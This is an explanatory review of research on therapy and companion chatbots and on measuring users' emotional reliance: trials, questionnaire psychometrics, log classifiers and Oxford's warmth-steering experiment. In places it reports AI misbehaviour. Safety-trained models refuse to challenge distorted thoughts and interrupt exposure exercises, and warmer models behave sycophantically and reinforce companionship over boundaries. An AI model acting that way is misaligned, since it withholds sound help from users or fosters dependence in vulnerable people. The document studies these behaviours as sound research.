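In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to ordinary ChatGPT, no chatbot, or ChatMind, a therapy chatbot that follows a short, goal-centred form of therapy. Both chatbot groups were to hold nine conversations over three weeks. On a scale of 0 to 27, depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. Patients generally need a change of about 3.3 points to notice a difference. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or wellbeing.

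ChatMind did not beat ChatGPT on any measure, but the trial was too small to establish that they are equally good. More than a third of participants skipped the final survey, and the results are compatible with an advantage of more than two points for either chatbot. The ChatGPT group was also told to talk three times a week about whatever was bothering them, a routine most people who confide in ChatGPT do not have.

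Longer trials are rare. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on one with 400 participants that found no effect on anxiety or depression after 12 months. The trial tested a maternal health chatbot, so it is weaker evidence about chatbots that deliver a course of therapy.

Reviews that pool many trials mostly find that therapy-style chatbots have a modest benefit for depression and little for anxiety. They express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten trials and practically none on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots chose from stored replies, so the result is weak evidence about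 current ones. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 trials of generative chatbots, which estimated the effect on depression at 0.21, though a stricter calculation could not rule out zero. The reviewers judged 14 of the trials to be at high risk of bias. They also found no stronger alliance with generative chatbots than with other conversational programs.

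Reviewers disagree about whether therapy-style chatbots still show a benefit when compared with an active control. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) found effects on depression of 0.60 against active controls and 0.49 against passive ones, a difference that chance could explain. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), which covers university students, found a benefit against little or no help but no reliable benefit against another conversational program. An "active" control can be an e-book or a second chatbot, and the chatbot is probably harder to outperform. The student comparison with another program comes from only two trials, both of which tested a program called MYLO against a version of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot that turns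 people's words back to them. If ELIZA does about as well, part of the benefit may come from putting a problem into words.

### Therapy chatbots, companions and general-purpose assistants

Kuta and colleagues compared ChatGPT with ChatMind for three weeks in people who were not in psychiatric treatment. Differences in design matter more when someone is seriously unwell or keeps using a chatbot for months, so ChatGPT's results in this study may not mean that the kind of chatbot hardly matters for troubled people in general.

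Therapy aims at something outside the conversation, such as sleeping through the night or driving on the motorway again, whereas a companion chatbot can fulfil its purpose by being good company. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Heinz and colleagues wrote that companion chatbots can be highly engaging but developers have not trained or evaluated them to treat clinical symptoms. A general-purpose assistant has no particular aim for the user's mental health unless the user or deployer gives it one.

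Human therapy also has time limits, with sessions of about fifty minutes and the rest of the week for clients to try things out alone. Some therapy chatbots keep part of this structure. Woebot's conversations were short, and ChatMind's sessions lasted about 10 or 30 minutes. Therabot, however, gave its users unlimited access, as companions and assistants commonly do within the limits of a user's plan. Unlimited access helps people who panic at three in the morning, but it also means they never have to find out whether they could have calmed down on their own.

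They differ most in how they respond to a mistaken belief. Suppose the driver types that his wife left because nobody could stand living with him. A companion might tell him that it loves talking to him, and an assistant might say that he is being too hard on himself and suggest ways to meet people. A CBT therapist would be more likely to ask why he thinks so, and whether anything in the past twenty years contradicts it. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) cites a comparison by Scholich and colleagues in which licensed therapists drew people out with further questions, while general-purpose chatbots reassured them too much and gave advice too early.

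Making a model more cautious does not necessarily fix this problem. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested models on established forms of therapy and found that they refused to challenge distorted thoughts. They also interrupted to calm patients during imaginal exposure, in which a patient deliberately relives a frightening memory until it becomes less frightening. The exercise works only if the patient stays with the fear. The paper attributes these failures to training on human ratings, which taught the models to be helpful and safe. Developers who want a chatbot to do therapy have to counteract some of the effects of this training.

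Therapy chatbots generally have a planned route to human help. Therabot showed a button that called the emergency services or a crisis line, and staff were ready to intervene. Limbic Care checks each message for signs of crisis and directs users to support services. For the ChatGPT group, Kuta and colleagues relied on OpenAI's built-in safeguards. A therapist can offer much more than a crisis number on a screen, such as telephoning a doctor or seeing the client again the next day.

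Finally, a licensed therapist has a professional and legal duty to keep what she hears confidential, with narrow exceptions such as a serious danger to someone's life. A company does not automatically take on that duty because its chatbot sounds like a therapist. What happens to the driver's remark about drinking depends on the deployer's privacy policy and on the data protection and AI therapy laws where he lives. This is true even of apps with a clinical purpose. Woebot's users, for example, agreed at registration that the company could use their anonymised data for research.

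### Reliance as part of treatment

A good therapist teaches a client to do alone what they have done together, and the two of them plan for the end of therapy. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions loses income when a user no longer needs the chatbot and cancels. If its designers compare two versions and keep the one that retains more subscribers, they may unintentionally choose the version that leaves people less able to manage alone.

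Chatbot companies and human therapists both earn money from clients who stay. But a therapist with a waiting list can replace a client who leaves, and her profession expects her to end treatment that no longer helps. A chatbot can talk to all its users at once, so a user who leaves does not make room for another. The financial incentive to encourage heavy use is weaker than the incentive to encourage long subscriptions. The company pays for the computing power each message uses, so at a flat monthly price its most profitable customer may be one who seldom logs in. The existence of an incentive also does not by itself show that any company has acted on it.

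The counterargument is that leaving is not always the right goal. People with recurrent depression may need support for years, as people with asthma need an inhaler, and people don't think less of a support group because its members keep coming. Attachment theory predicts that dependable comfort can make a person more independent by serving as a secure base. Many people also have no therapist to move on to. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, described how a chatbot could help patients who do have a therapist work through the exercises assigned between sessions.

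Reliance on a chatbot can be healthy for one user and unhealthy for another, and how often someone returns does not settle which it is. Therapeutic reliance helps the person with the rest of their life. A driver might do a breathing exercise with a chatbot every night for a year, and sleep better, drink less and ring his brother on Sundays. If he can't start a shift until the chatbot has told him he will cope, and needs to ask more often each month, his reliance is turning into dependence. It is also a bad sign if the chatbot has replaced the things it was meant to help him do, such as calling his brother.

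The trials provide little evidence about which of these is more common. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a 2024 analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months after chatbot treatment. That could mean chatbots comfort people without teaching them anything lasting, or some people need to keep using them. To find out, researchers would have to withdraw the chatbot from some users after treatment and see how they managed. Heinz and colleagues stopped Therabot's daily prompts after four weeks, but everyone in the treatment group could still open the app when the final results were collected.

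## Measuring emotional reliance

Researchers could measure how much the bus driver relies on his chatbot by giving him a questionnaire, searching his conversations for signs of reliance, or observing what he and the chatbot do. The results may differ. For example, he might sincerely say that he could stop tomorrow, while the app's records show him typing until three every morning.

### Questionnaires and their origins

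Most published scores of emotional reliance come from questionnaires. People rate statements, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers add up or average the ratings. Many of these questionnaires began as measures of something else, which affects what counts as dependence.

The Affective Dependence Scale, which Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues published in 2022, measures emotional dependence on other people. Researchers adapt it by replacing references to a person with references to chatbots. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) used statements such as "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" and "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots". The adaptation can make a statement ambiguous. "I sincerely believe that I need AI chatbots more than others" could mean needing chatbots more than other people do,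 or needing them more than one needs other people, which would be far more worrying.

The MIT and OpenAI randomised trial also used an adapted version of this scale. In *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined items from the scale with items from another about rapport with robots. They gave the resulting five statements to 1,622 Chinese pupils aged 10 to 19.

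The 20-item Conversational AI Dependence Scale comes from research on addiction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, define dependence on AI as a technology addiction. They drew on the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of addiction:

- salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts
- mood modification: it changes how they feel
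- tolerance: they need more and more of it
- withdrawal: they feel bad without it
- conflict: it causes trouble with other people or with duties
- relapse: they go back to it after stopping

To write the questionnaire, the researchers interviewed 31 students who rated themselves as highly dependent, and borrowed from existing scales for smartphones, social media, short videos and gaming, one of which includes the statement "I increasingly crave using social media." The questionnaire has four parts: uncontrollability (frequent and growing use), withdrawal (unpleasant feelings when, say, the server crashes), mood modification (using the chatbot to feel better) and negative impact (conflict with relationships, work or study).

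*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) tested a Spanish version of the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale on 200 students in Paraguay. One statement, translated back into English, is "If I could not use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable". Others are about opening a chatbot before starting work, keeping one running in the background and asking it for help with tasks one could easily do alone. Only 5% of the students used chatbots mainly for emotional support, while 59.5% used them mainly for academic questions. A high score may therefore have little to do with emotional reliance.

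*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces the fourth scale, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). Its statements are based on interviews with 52 people who confided in a chatbot or saw it as a friend or partner. The scale has 20 items in four groups. The emotional realism items include "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me." One separation anxiety item is about feeling heartbroken if an update left the AI unable to recognise the user. The emotional investment items cover sharing good news with the AI and comforting it, and the romantic intimacy items include "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI."

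### What factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha can show

The makers of the HAABI took 49 statements into their statistical tests and kept 20. They chose them largely by factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many answers. In its simplest form, with one hidden variable, it assumes that

answer to statement i = λᵢ × F + eᵢ

where F is the person's level of the hidden factor, λᵢ is the statement's "loading" (how strongly the answer depends on the factor) and eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. If all the variables are in standard units and one factor explains everything the answers have in common, the correlation between any two answers should equal the product of their loadings.

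In the results from Paraguay, a single factor describes the answers fairly well, though not perfectly. "Life without AI chatbots would be uncomfortable" has a loading of 0.873, and preferring chatbots to other people or activities has one of 0.807. The model predicts a correlation of 0.70 between them, and the actual correlation is 0.73. Keeping a chatbot open in the background has a loading of only 0.538. Its predicted correlation with the preference for chatbots is 0.43, but the actual correlation is 0.32.

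Researchers usually run the factor analysis twice. An exploratory analysis estimates how many factors there are, and a confirmatory analysis tests that structure on different people. Lu Chen and colleagues split 474 users with some emotional tie to an AI in half to do this. They had expected six themes but found four factors, which fitted the second half clearly better than a single factor did.

Factor analysis shows which answers go together, but researchers decide what to call each group. The HAABI's separation anxiety factor includes "When the AI fails to understand me, it makes me angry or upset." Someone who gets frustrated with a voice assistant could agree with that item without feeling separation anxiety.

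The researchers also dropped every reverse-scored statement, such as one describing the AI as ultimately just a program, because answers to those statements clustered separately from the rest. Agreeing with any remaining statement raises the score, so a person who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content will appear to have a strong bond.

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the statements in a scale:

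α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of statements, and variance measures how widely scores are spread. If answers to different statements are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the variances for each statement, and alpha is zero. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, their total scores vary much more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7.

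For the eight-item scale in Paraguay, the item variances add up to about 25.6 and the variance of the total score is about 112.4, so Cronbach's alpha is 8/7 × (1 − 25.6/112.4), or about 0.88. Barrios and colleagues report 0.833, which does not match the standard deviations in their paper, but both figures are high. The HAABI's alpha is 0.905.

A high alpha does not show that a scale measures dependence. Suppose we replaced "AI chatbots" with "my glasses" in the eight-item scale. Short-sighted people would agree that they would feel anxious without their glasses, that they need them before starting work and that life without them would be uncomfortable. People with good eyesight would disagree with all three, so alpha would be high even though the scale was measuring eyesight.

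Alpha also rises when a scale is longer or more repetitive. If every pair of statements has a correlation of 0.3, eight statements give an alpha of 0.77 and twenty give 0.90. The five statements in Zhao and colleagues' study have an alpha of 0.948, which implies that their average correlation is nearly 0.8 and that they are nearly redundant.

### Other evidence for the scales

Researchers have to compare a scale with other measures to find out what it measures. Yuanyuan Chen and colleagues surveyed 892 Chinese students and found that scores on their dependence scale correlated with depression (0.43) and anxiety (0.49). In Paraguay, scores on the eight-item scale had almost no correlation with either (0.10 and 0.07, neither statistically significant). The two scales have almost the same name, but only the Chinese results link dependence to poorer mental health.

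Both the students and the questions differed. The Chinese scale includes harm in its definition of dependence. Its negative impact part, which covers conflict with real-life relationships, had a correlation of 0.78 with a separate measure of difficulties with friends, but the two measures partly overlap. Using a chatbot to cheer oneself up also raises a student's dependence score, through the mood modification part, but that part had a much weaker correlation with depression (0.27) and practically none with overall wellbeing (0.05).

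None of the researchers who made these scales offers a clinical cut-off, a score above which a person probably has a disorder. Setting one requires an independent way to tell who has the disorder, usually an interview with a clinician. The two-question depression screen used in Paraguay has been tested this way. About 83% of people with major depression score 3 or more on it, and about 92% of people without it score below 3. Nobody can set a cut-off for chatbot dependence until clinicians agree on what counts as dependence, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that no official diagnosis exists for addiction to social chatbots.

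Without a cut-off, researchers decide for themselves what counts as "high" or "moderate" dependence. Yuanyuan Chen and colleagues call dependence among Chinese students relatively high, but the average in their validation sample was 3.83 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly above the midpoint. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a study in which 76% of 1,000 users showed "light to moderate dependence". That figure depends on where the study drew the line between no dependence and light dependence, and it can't be used to estimate how many people need help.

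### Conversation logs

Companies that run chatbots can examine what users type instead of surveying them. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, producing about 36 million classifications. Each classifier used a language model to label a conversation on one narrow question, such as whether the user was seeking support, so the team could study the conversations without people reading them. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

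Emotional conversations were uncommon, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. An average across all users would therefore hide the people most likely to be reliant. Unlike questionnaires, the logs don't depend on users remembering or admitting how often they sought comfort.

A log contains only what someone chose to type into one product. It does not show whether that person called a relative afterwards or lay awake when the service was down. A classifier may also label a love scene in a story as a declaration of love, and it will miss a person who is deeply attached but never says so.

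In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. These signs included an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be around 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can alter the figures considerably.

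### Rare cases and false alarms

When unhealthy attachment to a chatbot is rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag more unaffected users than affected ones. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are unhealthily attached, and a classifier, with error rates invented for this example, catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 1,350 attached users and 9,985 others, so about 88% of the users it flagged would be false positives.

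| | Unhealthily attached | Not unhealthily attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, are true cases. The classifier is wrong about just 1% of the unaffected users, but there are so many of them that its false alarms swamp the people it was looking for. The general formula is

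share of flags that are correct = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. A company that counted flags in this example would report that 1.1% of its users were affected, more than seven times the true share. If OpenAI's 0.15% is a plain count of flags, its classifier must have a specificity well above 99%, because at 99% false alarms alone would come to about 1%. But a specificity of 99.85% would produce 0.15% in false alarms even if no user were unhealthily attached, so the estimate is hard to interpret without the classifier's error rates.

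Running a second classifier with the same accuracy on the 11,335 flagged users would keep about 1,215 true cases and only 100 false ones, so about 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first. If both are language models that mistake role-play for sincere affection, for example, the second won't remove those false flags.

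The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does when it flags a user. Suggesting a break does very little harm to someone flagged by mistake, but cutting off their access to the chatbot could harm them a lot.

### Signs of reliance in companion chats

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 harms that may come from a relationship with a chatbot. Three to five people read and coded each of 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that consisted only of role-play.

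At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and at least one harm in 10.5%. The most common behaviours were mild. Users shared details of their private lives, or treated the chatbot as a companion with experiences of its own (one asked about its life as a spy). More serious signs were rare. In five conversations, users said they had no need to talk to other people, and the readers found compulsive return in only one. As in OpenAI's logs, a few people accounted for much of the total. Five conversations contained 60.7% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours.

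The lists of harms and reliance behaviours overlap. The taxonomy counts "dependency" and "attachment" as harms, but emotional dependence on the AI is also listed as a reliance behaviour. Some of the association between reliance and harm therefore comes from how the categories are defined.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether open-source language models could detect the behaviours automatically. At least one set-up performed satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. The two failures were compulsive return and having no need to talk to others, which are arguably the closest to dependence. The test had only one example of the first and five of the second, so good results were very unlikely.

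The researchers tested the detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and they warn that accuracy would differ at natural rates. By the earlier formula, if a detector had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 96% of its flags would be correct at one in five. Distress about the bond, such as fearing that the AI no longer cares, appeared in only 27 of 12,726 user messages. At that rate, about 16% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

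Compulsion may also be hard to find in a transcript because people seldom mention it. Records of when and how often they return should reveal more, but time spent is a weak guide too. HAABI scores correlated at only 0.27 with daily time spent with the AI, compared with 0.44 for the share of the interaction that was emotional. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) points out that people with similar amounts of use may be casually enjoying the chatbot, occasionally seeking reassurance or making it central to how they manage their emotions. Researchers can learn more by watching what people do when a chatbot is about to go away, as Kirk and colleagues did by letting participants choose whether to say goodbye.

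### Whether the chatbot encourages reliance

These measures all concern the user, but researchers can also test the chatbot by sending it messages that seem to come from a reliant person and scoring its replies. If the driver writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands him, it could reply that it will always be there for him, or it could respond kindly and ask about his brother.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a test of this kind called INTIMA, with 368 prompts. In all four models they tested, replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than replies that maintained boundaries. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in its own tests, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. These percentages measure how well the models followed OpenAI's own rules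 in conversations it chose, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users receive a bad reply.

A test of single replies can miss effects that build up over time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that one supportive message may be appropriate, but dozens that encourage someone to withdraw from other people may not be. A clingy reply in a test also doesn't prove that such replies make users more reliant. To show that, researchers have to randomly assign people to chatbots that behave differently and follow them for weeks.

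### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about what high scores on the questionnaires mean. Some see a behavioural addiction, like compulsive gambling, while others see an attachment, like the bond with a partner or parent. A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies and found no proof of either.

The questionnaires can't easily settle whether emotional reliance is addiction or attachment, because the same answer supports both views. Feeling anxious without the chatbot counts as withdrawal in a theory of addiction and as separation distress in a theory of attachment. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares those reactions to withdrawal, while accepting that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. Grief alone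 doesn't show addiction, since people also grieve when a friend moves abroad.

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue for treating intensive chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, partly because of clinical reports that it has destabilised vulnerable people. They do not test this framework. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes more direct evidence. Researchers analysed 318 online posts and found all six of Griffiths's components of addiction, including relapse in teenagers who went back days or weeks after trying to stop.

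This kind of relapse is a sign of impaired control. However, finding six components across 318 posts does not show that any one teenager had all six. The Drexel summary also describes salience as a deepening emotional attachment to chatbots in place of people. That definition makes attachment evidence of addiction, so the study provides no way to distinguish the two.

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. According to Milton and colleagues, the paper's concern is that criteria borrowed from substance use can make ordinary behaviour count as a disorder. One such criterion is mood modification, but people also listen to music, go running and phone family to feel better. The objection is weaker against questions about failed attempts to stop or harm to work and sleep, because these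 would be worrying with any activity.

The evidence for attachment has similar gaps. According to Harvard's summary of De Freitas's working paper, companion users show all four markers of attachment. Part of his evidence comes from Xie and Pentina's interviews, which can't show that the bond works like one between people, for example by making someone more willing to face something frightening.

Milton and colleagues compared the scales with people's own sense of being dependent. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they felt dependent. Yet these 74 people's overall scores were on the "disagree" side of every dependence measure. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the same as everyone else's.

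Milton and colleagues conclude that existing measures fail to capture what young adults mean by dependence. Participants described using chatbots constantly and handing over their schoolwork, decisions and coding until they felt their own abilities slipping. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship. Low scores on an emotional dependence scale may therefore have been accurate for most of them, since they were describing a different problem. One participant, though, felt the need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious, which is emotional reliance on a general-purpose product.

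People in this group who felt more dependent also tended to agree more strongly with the emotional statements, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. A scale can therefore rank people roughly by how dependent they feel without showing where dependence begins. In the survey, people who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups.

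The makers of the scales answer some of these objections in their papers. Lu Chen and colleagues say they are not trying to decide whether bonds with AI are real or harmful. In their survey, people with stronger bonds also tended to report that the AI made their lives more meaningful and optimistic (a correlation of 0.53), so a high HAABI score is no reason to assume that something is wrong. Barrios and colleagues say that frequent use for study should not count as dependence, although their scale includes an item about opening a chatbot before starting work.

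Yuanyuan Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their scale can identify students at risk. In support, students with higher scores had more depression, anxiety and sleep problems even after the researchers accounted for how long and how often they used AI, so the scale measures something that usage figures miss. But the researchers surveyed students only once, so they can't tell whether dependence on AI led to distress or the reverse.

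*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) suggests reserving the word "dependence" for cases of impaired control or harm to daily life. By that definition, most of the HAABI's items would measure attachment, and only parts of the Conversational AI Dependence Scale would measure dependence.

Studying people who lose a chatbot could test emotional reliance better than another questionnaire would. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. The editorial proposes separating the strength of a bond from "attachment dysregulation", a persistent difficulty in adapting when a particular AI relationship changes. It presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. To test it, researchers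 would have to measure both before a chatbot changed or shut down, then see whether poor adaptation predicted lasting distress better than the strength of the bond did.

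## How a chatbot's warmth changes attachment over weeks

In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute gave about 2,000 British adults warmer or colder versions of the same chatbot for four weeks. As the month went on, people found the warm versions less engaging but felt sadder when their conversations with them ended.

"Warm" here means relationship-seeking. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences, gradually shared more about themselves and acted as if they were invested in the user.

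### Turning the warmth up and down

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ (lambda) sets how much of it to add. Adding the whole vector (λ = 1) makes the model very warm, and subtracting it (λ = −1) makes the model cold and formal. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. If the bus driver wrote that he'd had a rotten shift, the cold version might list ways to recover from shift work, while the warm one might say it had been wondering how he was.

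To find the vector, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one warm and one cold reply in each pair. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and the cold one less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

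The study steered the models because participants could have overridden written instructions, although instructions would have been simpler. When simulated users asked a chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Users could change the manner of the unsteered version (λ = 0) as easily as that of the models that relied on instructions, so the main results exclude it and compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

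In a preliminary study, 297 people judged the chatbot warmer as λ increased and noticed hardly any loss of coherence. The model's score on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also rose, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. This range was somewhat wider than the one used in the trials. Because the warmer versions were also more sycophantic, the trials can't show whether people responded to the warmth or the sycophancy.

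### Two trials

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up, 1,996 completed at least one session and 1,820 reached the last one. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and answered questions about attachment on Fridays.

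A second trial, with 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool, had one session and a follow-up survey about a month later. Its participants were randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between warm and cold versions are much more reliable than comparisons between one session and twenty.

### How liking and wanting came apart

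Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette he barely enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot each day. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, the sadness people reported each Friday.

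| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold, averaged over the month | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +5.4 | Fell for warm versions, rose for cold |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose, faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell, faster with warmer versions |

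After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold versions. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about three points over the month.

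Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations. They were also losing a task that paid £12 an hour and that 93% said they had enjoyed, so some of the distress may have had little to do with the chatbot. But users of the cold versions lost the same pay and routine, so the chatbot's manner is the most likely reason for the six-point difference between the groups.

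One would also expect excitement to fade and attachment to grow in a good marriage. Kirk and colleagues argue that people in a healthy relationship come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. Much of the researchers' case for concern depends on that decline, but participants in a later trial felt more understood over time.

The nearest thing to a replication is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. People felt increasingly understood by the neutral version and even more so by the flattering one, although neither remembered earlier conversations.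 It is hard to say why the trials disagree, because they used different models and questions, and flattery is only part of warmth. People may not generally feel less understood by a chatbot as the novelty wears off.

However, feeling understood by the chatbot brought few of the benefits that feeling understood by another person tends to bring. Users of the flattering version felt no better understood by other people than users of the neutral version. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others.

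Sadness is also not quite the same as wanting. People show a craving by what they do to satisfy it, but participants could not open the chatbot whenever they liked. At the end, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. After adjusting for answers at the start, users of the warm versions scored 5.8 points higher than users of the cold ones. In the single-session trial, warmth made no difference to this answer a month later. But stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. Most people in Guingrich and Graziano's trial stopped using Replika soon after the researchers were no longer paying them to use it.

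### Topic and memory

Discussing personal matters rather than debating policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warmth did, and comfort with self-disclosure by 6.7 points. Part of the effect on reliance comes from how it was measured, because taking the chatbot's advice counts towards the score and people who spend the week debating policy have less advice to act on.

Emotional topics also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.4 points, and other experiments found similar effects. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes with an AI, people were more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. They answered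 immediately after the conversation, whereas Kirk and colleagues waited a month and found no remaining effect from a single session. One good conversation may change people's preferences only briefly unless others follow.

Memory had surprisingly little effect. People whose chatbot could draw on earlier conversations did not like it more than people whose chatbot started afresh every day, and their mental health was no different. They did rate it as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100. But the researchers scheduled every session, so the trial can't show whether memory brings back users who would otherwise have stopped using the chatbot.

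### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

Pharmacologists plot the effect of a drug against the amount given, and the result is called a dose-response curve. Kirk and colleagues did the same with warmth, fitting a curve of the form

rating = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

People liked the chatbot best, and became most attached to it, when it was moderately warm, at around λ = 0.5. For both liking and attachment, b was positive while c and d were negative, so the bλ term raises the curve as the chatbot gets warmer and the other two terms lower it at the warm end. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the study tested only five values of λ.

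Users liked the warmest version of the chatbot less than the moderately warm one, which gave them some protection against a chatbot that gushes. But liking and attachment peaked at roughly the same level of warmth, so a company that tuned its chatbot purely for popularity would also arrive at the version people found hardest to part with.

By contrast, the warmer the chatbot was, the more inclined people were to believe that AI is really conscious, with no sign of a peak. Most remained sceptical, and the average difference between warm and cold versions was 4.9 points.

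### Who chose to say goodbye

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but did not increase their pay.

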